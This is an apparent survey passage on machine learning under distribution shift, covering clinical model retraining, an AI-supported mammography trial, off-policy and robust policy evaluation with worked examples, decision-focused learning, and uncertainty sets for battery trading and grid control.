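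Updating the model after a detected shift worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule or leaving it unchanged. Training on longer periods of data made the updated model worse, because it overfitted and forgot earlier patterns. The monitor cannot detect concept shift, a change in how patients' records relate to their outcomes, if the records still look the same.

Both studies support retraining, but they tested it by replaying old records, so the model could not affect anyone's care. Reports from live use are still rare, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* mentions only a few recent ones.

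### A screening system tested in use

The strongest evidence comes from trials that randomly assign patients to care with or without the model. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious findings.

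Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 of every 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 of every 1,000 screened without it, a 12% reduction. The true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial ruled out the 20% increase set beforehand as the limit but did not prove a reduction.

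Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so the trial shows what the system did in this programme. Applying the result elsewhere requires further assumptions. The gain in detection was similar across ages and breast densities, so a programme with a different mix of women would probably benefit too. The trial is weaker evidence for other scanners or later versions of the software. It compared the system with having two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in many programmes, including Germany's, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, both the gain in detection and the reduction in workload could differ.

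*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* provides some direct evidence on other sites. The AI system performed consistently across five screening services with different practices. It found more cancers than the first radiologist (9.3 versus 7.5 per 1,000 women) but also recalled more women for further tests (6.5% versus 5.5%). A programme that adopts such a system should check its own recall rate as well as the number of cancers found.

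### Estimating a new rule from old records

Hospitals can't run a trial for every possible treatment rule. Off-policy evaluation uses records made under an old rule to estimate how well a new one would have worked. Let x be the patient's recorded condition, a the treatment and r the result. The old rule chose treatment a with probability β(a | x), and the new one would choose it with probability π(a | x).

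Suppose doctors gave a drug to 80% of 500 patients with severe disease and 20% of 500 patients with mild disease.

| Patients | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 280 (70%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 360 (90%) |

The drug looks harmful only because doctors gave it mainly to the sickest patients. Overall, 74% of treated patients survived, compared with 82% of untreated ones.

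To estimate survival if everyone got the drug, one can weight each record by π(a | x)/β(a | x), which plays the same role as the density ratio in importance weighting. Treated severe patients get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, treated mild patients get 1/0.2 = 5, and untreated patients get 0. The estimate is

(280 · 1.25 + 90 · 5)/1,000 = 80%.

The same calculation gives 70% if nobody got the drug. Under the old rule, 78% survived.

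Another option is to fit a model that predicts the outcome for each condition and treatment, then average its predictions under the new rule. In this example, the model would predict 70% survival for treated severe cases and 90% for treated mild ones, which again gives 80%. Weighting has high variance when the old rule rarely chose the new treatment, while an outcome model can be biased.

The doubly robust method combines weighting with an outcome model by adding the weighted average of the model's errors to the model's estimate. If the model wrongly predicted 80% survival for treated mild cases, its estimate would be 75%. The 100 treated mild patients survived 10 percentage points more often than predicted, and each has a weight of 5. Averaged over all 1,000 patients, the correction is 100 · 0.1 · 5/1,000, or 5 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the correct 80%. The method is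 unbiased if either the weights or the outcome model is correct.

All three methods need records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If the doctors had judged severity by eye and not written it down, every method would estimate that the drug does harm.

### The worst plausible value

Future patients may differ from those in the records. A robust evaluation computes the new rule's lowest value over all distributions in an ambiguity set. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier methods by Si and colleagues (2020) and Kallus and colleagues (2022) that use a KL ball as the ambiguity set. The lowest value then follows from the dual form given earlier for KL balls, with −r as the loss.

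Suppose the hospital expects severe cases to rise to at most 70% of patients. If nothing else changes, survival when everyone gets the drug could fall from 80% to 0.7 · 70% + 0.3 · 90% = 76%. A KL ball needs a radius of 0.082 to include this change. But the worst survival rate in that ball is 62%, because the adversary can also make deaths more common among patients of the same severity. Guo and colleagues criticise such sets for this reason.

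Their own method assumes that the outcome for a given patient and treatment stays the same. It estimates outcomes with the robust regression described earlier, which moves predictions toward a baseline where records are scarce. With the settings from the earlier numerical example, if a combination of patient and treatment is 100 times as common under the new rule as in the records, the prediction lies halfway between the fitted value and the baseline. For example, a fitted survival rate of 90% and a baseline of 50% would give a prediction of 70%. This is cautious only if the baseline is pessimistic, and a baseline of 50% would be too favourable for a treatment that only 30% of patients survive.

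Guo and colleagues tested the method on nine standard classification datasets, where a correct label counted as a good outcome. Their estimators were the most accurate in over 90% of the 360 settings in which only the rule changed, and in over 72% of the 1,260 in which the mix of cases changed too. When the density ratio had to be estimated, ignoring the change in the mix of cases usually worked better than correcting for it. The tests included no patient records, and no unrecorded factors influenced the choice of action.

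### Training a predictor for its decision

The Perth study shows that a model with a good AUC can give poor bed forecasts. Decision-focused learning avoids such mismatches by training a predictor to minimise the loss from the decisions based on it, instead of its prediction error.

Suppose a grid operator can start a backup generator for $10,000 to prevent a possible power shortage that would cost $100,000. Starting it saves money on average if the probability of a shortage exceeds 10%. The true probability is 2% on mild evenings and 12% on hot ones, and the two are equally common. The table compares two forecasters.

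| | Forecast, mild | Forecast, hot | Root-mean-square error | Average cost | Average cost if starting costs $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2% | 9% | 2.1 points | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Forecaster B | 7% | 20% | 6.7 points | $6,000 | $8,500 |

A is more accurate, but its small error on hot evenings puts its forecast below the threshold, so the operator leaves the generator off. B's errors are larger but don't lead to a wrong decision. The last column shows the drawback of training for a single decision. If starting the generator costs $15,000, the threshold rises to 15%, and B leads to the wrong decision instead of A. A decision-focused predictor may therefore need retraining when prices change, even if weather and demand stay the same.

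A choice between two options is hard to train on, because a slightly different forecast usually leads to the same decision, leaving no gradient. Choices such as how much to charge a battery can vary smoothly with the forecast. Training can then use how the network's parameters affect the forecast, how the forecast affects the optimal decision, and how the decision affects its cost.

### Uncertainty sets for batteries

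*Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Representations* (Yeh, 2026) applies this idea to the uncertainty around a forecast. Robust planners often choose the decision with the best worst-case result across a prediction set. If the set has 90% coverage, the actual result is at least as good as that worst case 90% of the time. But two sets with the same coverage can lead to different decisions.

Suppose a battery owner buys power in the morning at $20 to $40 per unit and sells it in the evening at $50 to $70. Each cycle causes $15 of wear. The evening price is always $30 above the morning price, so the profit is always $15. A rectangular set that treats the two price ranges separately also includes buying at $40 and selling at $50, which loses $5, so the robust decision is not to trade. A narrow diagonal set, which includes only pairs of prices about $30 apart, still covers every real case,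 and the robust decision is to trade.

Yeh trains a neural network to shape such sets for the decision and uses conformal prediction to set their size. In battery-storage tests, with and without distribution shift, the learned sets led to lower costs than sets built without regard to the decision and had similar coverage. Conformal prediction does not guarantee the target coverage under distribution shift.

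A battery owner may also want to limit losses on the worst days. Yeh extends conformal methods to control the conditional value at risk, the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases. In the battery tests, a single factor scales all the planned trades. If the worst 5% of days lose $1,200 on average and the limit is $600, halving every trade meets the limit. Training the forecaster to account for this scaling can allow larger trades at the same risk. On medical images of tumours, the same approach kept the share of missed tumour tissue at the chosen limit, with far fewer false positives than calibration after training.

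### Controlling voltage in an unknown grid

In a local power grid, the effect of a control action on voltage depends on which lines are connected, and the operator may not know the exact layout. Yeh developed a controller that learns the layout during operation and is guaranteed to make only a finite number of mistakes.

A simplified example shows how such a guarantee is possible. Suppose the voltage is 6% above nominal and the limit is 5% above. One unit of correction lowers it by 2 percentage points in layout A and by 0.5 in layout B. A controller that assumes layout A applies one unit. If the voltage falls only to 5.5%, it is still above the limit, but the controller can now rule out A. If there are ten possible layouts and one is correct, each such mistake rules out at least one wrong layout, so the controller can make at most nine mistakes. This argument holds only if the layout stays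 fixed and measurement noise cannot cause the controller to rule out the correct one. It limits the number of violations, but not their severity.

Yeh also built simulations of electric-vehicle charging, electricity markets, data centres and buildings, with realistic changes in conditions. Standard reinforcement learning performed poorly under these changes, and distributionally robust versions could do better.

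### When caution does harm

Planning for the worst outcome in a prediction set is safe only if the planner counts the harm of every option, including doing nothing. Suppose a model cannot rule out sepsis, so its prediction set contains both "sepsis" and "no sepsis". The table gives each result a value from 0 to 100.

| Decision | Sepsis | No sepsis | Worst case | Average if the risk of sepsis is 12% |
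|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give antibiotics now | 80 | 95 | 80 | 93.2 |
| Wait | 60 | 100 | 60 | 95.2 |

A hospital that treats only when the model is certain would wait, and waiting has the worse worst case. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. A hospital following the worst-case rule would give antibiotics instead, but that rule ignores probabilities. With these values, treatment is better on average only above a risk of 20%. In the Michigan study, 12% of alerts were genuine, and at that risk waiting is better on average. A quick check by a nurse may be better than either option, because it can raise or lower the estimated risk before anyone decides on treatment.

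The same problem arises when a hospital decides whether to adopt a new treatment rule. In the earlier example, giving everyone the drug had a worst-case survival rate of 62% in the KL ball, compared with 78% in the records under the old rule. A hospital that compared these figures would keep the old rule, but the comparison is unfair because only the new rule is evaluated under the worst change in patients and outcomes. If only the share of severe cases can change, the new rule is better whenever there are any severe cases. Compared with the old rule, it would save 20 more lives per 1,000 patients with the current mix, and 28 more if severe cases rose to 70%.
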